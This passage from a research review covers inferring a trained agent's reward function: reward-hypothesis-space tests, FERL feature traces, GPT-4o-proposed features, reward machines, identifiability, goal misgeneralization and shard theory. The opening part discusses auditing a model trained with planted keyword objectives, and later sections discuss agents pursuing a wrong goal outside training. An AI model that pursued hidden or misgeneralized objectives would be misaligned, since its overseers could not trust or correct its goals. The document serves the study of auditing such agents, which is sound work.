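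The framework also flags unusual inputs by the variance of the inferred reward, which had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. This is expected because the reward is a weighted sum, whose variance grows as the features move away from their averages. The flag still detected completions with planted keywords much better than the toxicity classifier did. But it could miss an objective outside the space if that objective concerns texts that look ordinary.

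The length of θ could give an auditor some evidence that a reward is missing from the hypothesis space. The study does not fix this length, and Bobu and colleagues point out that in such models it plays the role of β. A short θ would therefore indicate low situational confidence, although the prior also shortens θ by pulling the weights towards zero.

The framework's last stage is a stronger test because it retrains the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward inferred from the first round of data, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. The researchers knew to measure toxicity because they knew it was the objective. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have to compare the retrained model with the expert on many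 behaviours, and could still miss a difference they hadn't thought to look for.

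## Adding missing features to the space

A failed test shows that the hypothesis space lacks something, but not what to add. Most methods for adding missing features come from robotics, where a person who knows the missing feature can teach it to the robot. An investigator can't rely on a trained agent to teach its features, so the investigator has to propose them and test them by experiment.

### Building features from simpler ones

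Early methods built new features by combining simple ones. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) start with a large collection of component features and join the relevant ones with "and". They tested this on a simulated highway, where a "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane, a combination that a weighted sum of "fast" and "right lane" can't single out.

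| Method | Mispredictions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 0% | 2.41 |
| Features joined with "and" | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosting, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| Boosting, starting from all features | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Weighted sum | 27.0% | 1.07 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 |

Boosting also builds features. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's path from the path that the current reward recommends, then adds the classifier to the reward. Irrelevant features overwhelmed it when it started from the full set. When it started from one relevant feature, its driver matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane, so an investigator who checked only average speed would have accepted the wrong reward. Levine and colleagues think boosting fails because its classifiers compare only two paths, while their own method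 uses every state.

A year later, Levine, Popovic and Koltun replaced the logical rules with a smooth function of the features (*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, 2011). Their method also learned how relevant each feature was. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki generate candidate features as polynomials of the state variables, then select among them. For example, if x is a robot's position, a weighted sum of x and x² can reward the robot for staying near a particular point, which x alone can't do.

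All of these methods recombine quantities that somebody has already recorded. They could build "red and a cross" only if the record included shape.

Deep IRL replaces the list of features with a network trained to compute the reward from the raw state, but it needs far more varied data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. A single demonstration might equally suggest that the person likes upright cups or curved paths. A flexible network can represent all of these explanations, so the person has to give more demonstrations to rule out the wrong ones.

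In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) extract more information from each demonstration by training a network to score the person's movement above slightly altered versions of it. The network also learns from corrections and rankings. They report that it learned tasks more accurately than earlier methods, particularly new or unexpected tasks.

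### Teaching one feature at a time

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) introduce FERL, a method in which the robot asks the person for a different kind of data, called "feature traces". It does so when someone corrects it and its situational confidence falls below a threshold. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

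A network φ learns to give each state a number that falls along every trace. For two states s and s′, the model sets

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Training raises this probability for every pair in which s comes before s′ in a trace. It also pushes the probability towards one half for pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces, so that all traces span the same range of values. A few traces contain a lot of information. A trace of 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650, plus 90 pairs of starting or end points whose values should be equal.

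The new feature starts with a weight of zero in the reward. The robot then returns to the correction it couldn't explain and compares the feature's total along the planned path with its total along the corrected path. The larger the difference, the further the weight moves from zero.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep IRL on a real robot arm. In each of three tasks, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. FERL received up to 10 traces averaging 31 states, and deep IRL up to 10 demonstrations averaging 61. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). FERL improved steadily with more traces, while deep IRL showed no such trend with more demonstrations. But the people who gave the traces knew which feature was missing, so the comparison mainly shows how much that knowledge helps.

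The researchers also had to narrow the raw state, because a network trained on both positions and orientations picked up spurious correlations. They used only positions for some features and only orientations for others. Someone who didn't know which kind of feature was missing would have had to try both.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught a simulated arm three features by dragging it with a cursor. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When a single feature was missing, FERL with these novice features still beat deep IRL (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the physical robot.

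When the robot had to learn the whole reward from scratch, FERL did better overall than deep IRL with expert traces, although deep IRL eventually learned the simplest reward just as well. With novice traces, the two methods did not differ significantly. This may be because the errors in several imperfect features add up when a reward combines them. The awkward simulator probably also made the novices' traces worse. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so it remains untested whether people can teach a feature they have never put into words, such as comfort.

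### Naming a feature and editing the scene

A robot that names a feature and asks for new demonstrations needs less from its teacher, but it can't add to its list of features. Merker and colleagues tested this kind of request with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. Before giving demonstrations, participants heard which feature the robot was unsure of, watched it perform the task badly, or received no guidance.

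Rewards improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.016 to 0.018 in the other two conditions. Most of this difference came from how the program used the demonstrations. Once the robot had named a feature, the program could assume that people had attended to it, so it gave the new demonstrations more weight for that feature. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

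The study still shows that watching a failure is often not enough to diagnose it. People who saw the robot perform badly often misidentified the feature it was neglecting, even though they had just heard all four objectives of the task.

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm's posture, path length and distance from the edge of the table also change, so it is unclear which change the person wanted. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead replay the robot's movement unchanged while a person moves objects until the movement becomes acceptable. Because the robot's motion stays the same, no feature of that motion alone can explain the edit.

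In one test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. When the traces moved the robot, none of the four models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the traces moved the laptop, one model learned a feature close to the true one, using each object's type and its position relative to the robot's hand as input. FERL's original network failed even with these traces.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how other people would edit a scene. They also specified the object types by hand, so a preference that depended on an unlisted property would still be missing from the space. An edit can also be ambiguous, because moving the laptop away from the robot's path may also move it away from the cup.

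### Features proposed by language models

A language model can suggest a feature that the reward's designers left out. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give GPT-4o a description of the task and scene, along with two trajectories, one demonstrated by a person and one that is optimal under the current reward. GPT-4o names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it. Standard IRL then finds new weights, and the process repeats if the new trajectory still differs too much from the demonstration.

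The table shows how well the learned rewards worked after the researchers moved the relevant object. A score of 1 means the robot took the best available trajectory, and 0 the worst.

| What the missing feature concerned | Random trajectory | Reward on raw state | GPT-4o lists all features at once | GPT-4o adds one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Lava | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
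| Water | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Laptop | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Height above the table | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Person | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Rewards defined on the raw state did little better than chance. Adding features one at a time worked best, partly because GPT-4o included many irrelevant features when it had to list them all at once. The gain was small for the distance to a person, where letting GPT-4o choose both the features and the weights also scored 0.53.

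An investigator would face two further problems. In the simulations, the program determined when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, which an investigator doesn't know. The method also depends on the language model's priors about the task, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. In their prompt for the robot arm, they mention a fragile coffee cup and ask for a feature based on visible objects. That makes "distance to the laptop" an easy guess, but a trained agent may have learned a goal that no sensible person would want.

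Language models can also write the entire reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) show a model examples of expert and random behaviour and ask it for programs that score the expert's states higher. The model repeatedly revises the best programs after seeing which states they scored wrongly. In some tasks, the researchers also train an agent on the best program and add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples.

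With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs perfectly separated expert from non-expert states in 20 maze tasks, including on trajectories held back for testing. But in a new task that involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the program's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the true reward got no guidance before they succeeded, so a lack of guidance from the program can't explain the gap. The program may have rewarded states that appeared in neither the expert nor the non-expert examples.

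These programs are easy to read, which helps an investigator see what they leave out. But each one receives only the current state, so it can't express goals that depend on past events that the state doesn't record. Sapora and colleagues also found that the method struggled when the state was a long list of numbers, as in a simulated humanoid.

### What carries over to a trained agent

A trained agent won't demonstrate a feature it cares about by moving its arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. It can't edit a scene until the scene satisfies it, and even an agent that can talk may describe its objective wrongly. An investigator who suspects that the agent uses a certain concept can still give feature traces to turn that concept into a function of the raw state. But the function would capture the investigator's version of the concept, which might differ from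 the agent's.

The investigator can instead edit the environment and watch what the agent does. This reverses the method of Ngui and colleagues, who fix the robot's movement and let a person change the scene. The procedure would have four steps:

1. Propose a feature.
2. Build pairs of environments that differ only in that feature.
3. Measure how the agent's behaviour changes.
4. Keep the feature if it improves predictions in environments not used to fit the reward.

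A language model can propose missing features by comparing the agent's actual run with the run the current reward predicts. Proposals can also come from the agent's training history, from features found inside its network, or from logged quantities that vary unusually little. Merker and colleagues judge what counts as unusual by simulating agents that care about a feature and agents that don't.

The office robot values a room at −0.5 if it has carpet, plus 2 if it has a reachable socket, but its investigator listed carpet as the only feature and inferred a weight of +1.1 for it. To create the pairs, the investigator could build two identical bare rooms, equally far from the robot, and change one of them. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives the following results.

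| Change to one room | How often the robot picks that room |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Add a socket near the floor | 88% |
| Add a socket above desk height | 50% |
| Add carpet | 38% |

The natural logarithm of the odds is 2 for the low socket and −0.5 for carpet, which are the robot's true weights. None of the socket's effect can be wrongly attributed to carpet here because only one of them changes at a time. The high socket shows that the proposed feature should be "reachable socket", not "socket". In 200 runs with identical rooms, chance would rarely move the share by more than 7 percentage points, so even the effect of carpet would be visible.

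If an agent makes the same choice every time, there are no such percentages, but the investigator could move the room with the socket further away until the robot switches to the other room. The extra distance at which it switches measures how much the socket is worth to the robot. Ngui and colleagues suggest a similar use for edits that make a movement only just acceptable, but have not yet tested it.

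The last step is to test both rewards in a new building, where the robot chooses between a carpeted room without a socket and a bare room with a reachable one. The old reward predicts that the robot will pick the carpeted room 75% of the time, but it does so only 8% of the time. The average log-likelihood per choice is −1.30 nats under the old reward, which is worse than guessing (−0.69), and −0.27 under the reward that includes the socket. The investigator should therefore keep the socket feature.

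This step guards against some misleading results from the pairs. For instance, a robot might approach a socket on a bare wall only because it approaches any unfamiliar object there, and ignore sockets in ordinary rooms. Held-out environments can also show that a feature matters only in combination with another, such as a laptop that matters only if the cup is open. The investigator would then add the combination as a new feature, as Levine and colleagues did by joining features with "and".

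If a language model proposes 100 useless features and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass. The investigator should therefore check the final reward in environments that were not used to choose features. To decide when to stop adding features, they could compare the reward's accuracy with that of a more flexible model, such as Brown and Young's object scores.

Some features can't change on their own. Moving a socket also changes its distance from the door and the window, so the investigator needs several pairs in which these distances change differently. For a feature of the past, the two cases in a pair should differ only in their histories, as in the test with two copies of the corridor agent.

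Even a feature that passes all four steps may be only a means to something else. For example, sockets are only a means if the robot's goal is to charge its battery.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but mostly for other purposes.

| Step | Closest existing test | How it differs from the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a feature | Peng and colleagues' language model identified missing features from pairs of trajectories | The researchers chose the preferences, and most were ones people commonly have |
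| Build pairs | Ngui and colleagues moved objects while the robot's movement stayed fixed | The edits expressed a person's preference, not a trained agent's |
| Measure behaviour | Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and Brown and Young tested 276 pairs of objects | The experimenters already knew which features to vary |
| Check held-out predictions | Brown and Young compared several models on training histories kept out of the fit | They did not use the results to accept or reject proposed features |

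Combining the steps to find an unknown feature of a trained agent's goal extrapolates from these results. To test this directly, one team could train agents like Brown and Young's on goals with particular colours and shapes. A second team, given only "colour" as a feature, could then see whether the procedure leads them to "shape".

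## How wide the hypothesis space should be

A wider hypothesis space is more likely to contain the agent's real objective, but it also contains more wrong ones. Some of these take extra data to rule out. Others fit so well that no amount of data from the same environment can rule them out.

### Counting reward machines

Reward machines make the growth easy to count. With n nodes and m labels, a machine's transition table and its reward table have nm entries each. Every entry is one of n nodes in the first table and one of G possible rewards in the second, so the number of machines is

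n^(nm) × G^(nm).

With four labels and two reward values, this gives:

| Nodes | Machines | Fewest yes-or-no observations that could single one out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 3 | About 2.2 billion | 32 |
| 4 | About 281 trillion | 48 |

Extra labels are expensive too. Going from four labels to eight squares the count, so there are nearly 5 billion billion three-node machines.

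These totals include duplicates. Swapping the names of the second and third nodes changes the tables but not the machine's behaviour, and a machine that can never reach its third node behaves like a two-node machine. Topper and colleagues excluded machines with unreachable nodes and still had millions of candidates in small gridworlds. Each run of their search sampled between 1,000 and 10,000 machines, so it could easily miss the right one even when the space contained it.

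The last column of the table grows slowly because it is based on the assumption that every observation eliminates half of the remaining machines. Few observations eliminate that many. In the warehouse task that Shehab and colleagues studied, where a robot carries items between two cells, histories of three states left more than 150,000 candidate machines. The program then chose longer histories on which a sample of 100 candidates disagreed. All 15 trials had reached the correct set of solutions by the time the histories were 12 states long. Trials that used randomly picked histories had made almost no progress by 20 states.

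### The penalty for unused flexibility

Bayesian model comparison scores a whole space by P(data), the average of P(data | R) over its rewards, weighted by the prior.

A large hypothesis space spreads its prior over many rewards. If most of them predict behaviour that never happens, the average likelihood of the observed behaviour under the prior is low even when one reward fits perfectly.

The corridor with the key has three labels. With rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives 8 one-node machines and 4,096 two-node machines (treating the end of an episode as a return to the first node). Over 10 episodes, no one-node machine gives the agent's choices a probability above about one in a million. If the agent almost never errs, the correct two-node machine gives them a probability close to 1. With an equal prior on all 4,096 two-node machines, the average probability they give the agent's choices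 is therefore at least about 1 in 4,096.

So the evidence favours the two-node space by at least 256 to 1. Comparing only the best machine in each space gave a million to one, but that comparison leaves out the penalty for the other 4,095 machines. After five episodes, the same argument doesn't guarantee any advantage for the two-node space.

The result depends on the prior. Topper and colleagues used one that favours simple machines. It gives the correct machine a probability of about 1 in 813, which raises the guaranteed factor from 256 to about 1,290.

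Priors can matter much more when the rewards have continuous weights. Suppose the investigator of the office robot is considering a weight for power sockets. All weights between 1.75 and 2.25 fit the robot's choices equally well, and any other weight fits them badly. The data are 1,000 times more probable under the best-fitting weights than under a reward without sockets.

| Prior on the socket weight | Share of the prior that fits | Evidence for adding sockets |
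|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 1 in 20 | 50 to 1 in favour |
| Uniform from −500 to 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 to 1 against |

The two priors lead to opposite conclusions about whether the hypothesis space should include sockets. But once sockets are included, both priors give the same posterior for the weight, and so the same predictions in a new building. This is a good reason to judge an addition to the space by its predictions and to treat the model comparison as a rough guide.

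Topper and colleagues fixed the number of nodes in advance. They suggest that a sampling method called reversible-jump Monte Carlo could vary that number during the search, but they have not tried this.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

A policy's feasible set is the set of rewards that explain it perfectly. The set depends on the behavioural model, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines it separately for optimal, maximum-entropy and Boltzmann agents. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which changes to a reward keep it in the set.

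Some changes to a reward function leave an optimal agent's behavior the same. Potential shaping is one, because the terms it adds cancel along every path. Doubling every reward is another, but it makes a Boltzmann agent choose the best actions more often, so an investigator who knows β can detect the scale.

The third applies only if reward can depend on the next state. Suppose a step across ice ends on bare floor 80% of the time and in lava 20% of the time. A reward of 20 for the floor and −80 for the lava averages zero, as does a reward of 0 for both, so an agent would behave identically under either. But if the chance of slipping falls to 19%, the step's expected reward becomes 1 under the first and stays 0 under the second. Larger rewards and penalties could widen this gap, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it has no limit. Wherever the transition probabilities change at all, a reward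 that fits the old environment perfectly can imply any expected reward in the new one.

We can count how much ambiguity each widening of the hypothesis space adds. Suppose an investigator knows the exact policy of a Boltzmann agent on a 16-cell grid with four actions, along with β, γ and the transition function. The policy contains 48 independent numbers, three for each cell.

| Reward can depend on | Numbers in the reward | Numbers the policy leaves undetermined |
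|---|---|---|
| State | 16 | At least 1 |
| State and action | 64 | 16 |
| State, action and next state | 1,024 | 976 |

The 16 in the second row are the potentials, one per cell. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a matching formula for maximum-entropy agents in tasks of fixed length. Under this formula, for each assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy with those values. Most of the 976 in the last row concern jumps between distant cells, which never happen in this grid.

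The narrower spaces are less ambiguous partly because they settle questions by assumption. An investigator who lets reward depend only on state and action would fit the behavior of the agent on the ice perfectly, and would predict that a 19% chance of slipping makes no difference. That prediction is wrong if the agent has the reward of 20 and −80.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward in the feasible set gives the same answer to the question at hand, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Someone who wants an optimal policy for the same environment can use any reward in the set, but predicting what an agent will do in a different environment requires removing more of the ambiguity.

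### Watching one agent in several environments

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited data from one environment can leave a reward ambiguous. They model rewards as weighted sums of known features. If every path a robot can take through a building crosses the same amount of carpet, its behavior there can't reveal the weight it gives to carpet, but its behavior in a second building with a carpet-free route can.

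They also tested how much the choice of environments matters. In each test, they generated 50 gridworlds and held out 10. Their program picked environments that would reveal different facts about the reward. When it used demonstrations, it needed only about four to six. The resulting reward led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in the held-out gridworlds, but the same number of observations from randomly chosen environments did not. However, the program knew the true reward when it chose the environments, and the true reward was always in the hypothesis space.

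An investigator who doesn't know the reward can still choose environments well. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a simple method for cases where each state's reward is between −1 and 1. In every state, the demonstrator can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. The investigator adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and sees whether the demonstrator stays. Each answer halves the range of possible rewards for that state. Because one task tests every state at once, seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. The only thing left undetermined is a constant added to all the rewards, which never affects behaviour.

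A trained agent won't respond to a bonus that an investigator announces, but *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gets a similar result by changing only the environment. In one of its examples, an agent prefers state y, four steps away, to state x once x is at least 11 steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and each state gives its reward once, y's reward must be more than 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of x's. If the agent still chooses x at 10 steps, y's reward is less than about 53% of x's.

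These guarantees no longer hold if the investigator can't choose the environments, since they might all be alike. Amin and colleagues show that prediction is still possible. Their program proposes a policy for each new task and receives a demonstration only when that policy falls short by more than an allowed amount, ε. Whatever the tasks, the number of such failures is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features. Widening the space from 10 features to 100 therefore raises this limit more than a hundredfold. The limit holds only if the true reward is in the space.

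Data from several agents can also shrink the feasible set if the agents share a goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time on new states and actions.

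A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it always stays in the set of rewards consistent with the agent's behavior. Kim and colleagues treat this as a nuisance and propose ways to avoid selecting such rewards. It is a more serious problem for an investigator looking for misspecification, because an empty set would indicate that the true objective is missing from the hypothesis space, and the constant reward keeps the set from ever being empty.

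### Two goals with the same optimal policies

The ambiguity that the investigator faces also arises in training. Friedl and colleagues' result on goal-environment ambiguity concerns a training objective U and a substitute Ũ that have the same optimal policies in every training environment. The two goals must also diverge substantially, meaning that in some other environment, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly under U.

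The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Its policy is also optimal for U in every training environment, so training could produce this agent. In the environment where the goals diverge, it performs very badly as measured by U.

The proof makes the strong assumption that training may produce any agent that is optimal in the training environments, and it doesn't give the probability that the wrong goal will emerge. It also requires the two sets of optimal policies to be identical. The goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner meet this condition while the cheese is always in the corner, but a single level with the cheese elsewhere would break it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result on rare distinguishing levels covers that case.

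An investigator who sees only optimal behaviour in the training environments can't separate U from Ũ either. If the hypothesis space contains only U, the investigator will be confident in U. Adding Ũ makes the answer ambiguous, but it only removes confidence that the data never justified.

An imperfect agent's behaviour sometimes reveals more about its goal than an optimal agent's would. Suppose both goals reward reaching the exit, but only Ũ penalises stepping into lava, which lies off the best route. The optimal policies are the same, but a Boltzmann agent, which sometimes strays from the route, will step into lava less often under Ũ.

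### Whether the agent has a reward function at all

All of this assumes that some reward function describes the agent, which Alex Turner's work calls into question. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the trained agent need not represent reward or try to get it. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope and others, describes the result of training as a collection of tendencies, or "shards", that different situations activate.

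Turner's point about the training reward doesn't prevent an investigator from inferring goals, since the investigator need not assume that the agent pursues the reward used in training. Shard theory is a bigger problem, because there may be no single objective to find if an agent goes for cheese when cheese is close, heads for the corner otherwise, and has many other habits of this sort.

Every deterministic policy has some reward that fits it, but that reward may only list the agent's habits. A reward is useful if it predicts behaviour in new situations and is shorter than such a list. It can do this without corresponding to anything inside the agent.

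The investigator can turn a tendency into a feature, such as "cheese nearby". But with 10 such on-or-off conditions, weighting cheese separately in every combination would require 1,024 weights, and the reward would no longer be much of a summary of the agent's behaviour.

Evidence from maze agents is mixed. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied was drawn to cheese partly by its straight-line distance, which should not matter to an agent whose only goal is to reach it. Brown and Young's agents had mostly coherent preferences between objects, although all the tests used one kind of maze.

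Some experiments could help decide between the two views for a particular agent.

| Experiment | What favours a reward | What favours separate tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | The agent finds another route to the same place | The agent stalls or does something unrelated |
| Lengthen the walk to the cheese without moving it | The agent goes for the cheese less often | Its choice still follows the straight-line distance |
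| Offer objects A and B, then B and C, then A and C | The choices fit one ranking | The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Predict behaviour in a new kind of environment | The fitted reward beats a model that copies the agent's actions in similar situations | The copying model does as well or better |

The last experiment is the most informative because it directly tests whether the reward is a useful summary. The results of the others have alternative explanations. An agent may stall at a blocked route because it can't plan a new one, and a reward that also depends on which objects are present could produce the circular preferences. Whether a reward is a useful summary may also depend on the range of situations, since one reward could predict an agent well across a thousand mazes and fail in a different game.

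### Widening where a test fails

The evidence supports widening the hypothesis space where a test fails, and keeping the addition only if it improves predictions in environments not used for fitting.

The way a hypothesis space fails suggests what to add to it. If the agent acts differently in the same recorded state depending on its past, the space needs memory. If the agent consistently prefers one of two red objects, the space needs a feature other than colour. In the corridor, a second node raises the average log-likelihood from −0.69 nats per choice to nearly zero. A third node can't improve on that, so there is no reason to add one until the agent does something that two nodes can't explain.

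Testing on held-out episodes from the same environments is not enough. The reward programs of Sapora and colleagues passed that test, but one of them guided agents poorly in a new task.

Waiting for a failure works only if the tests can reveal one, so the investigator has to vary the environments before trusting a narrow hypothesis space. The first step is to separate features that always occurred together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

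When several rewards pass every test, the investigator should keep them all and build an environment where they predict different behaviour. Choosing the simplest can discard the correct one. In a block-stacking task described by Shehab and colleagues, the smallest reward machine did not distinguish success from failure. If each new kind of environment requires another feature, and a model that copies the agent's actions predicts its behaviour just as well, the investigator should consider that no reward function may summarise this agent.
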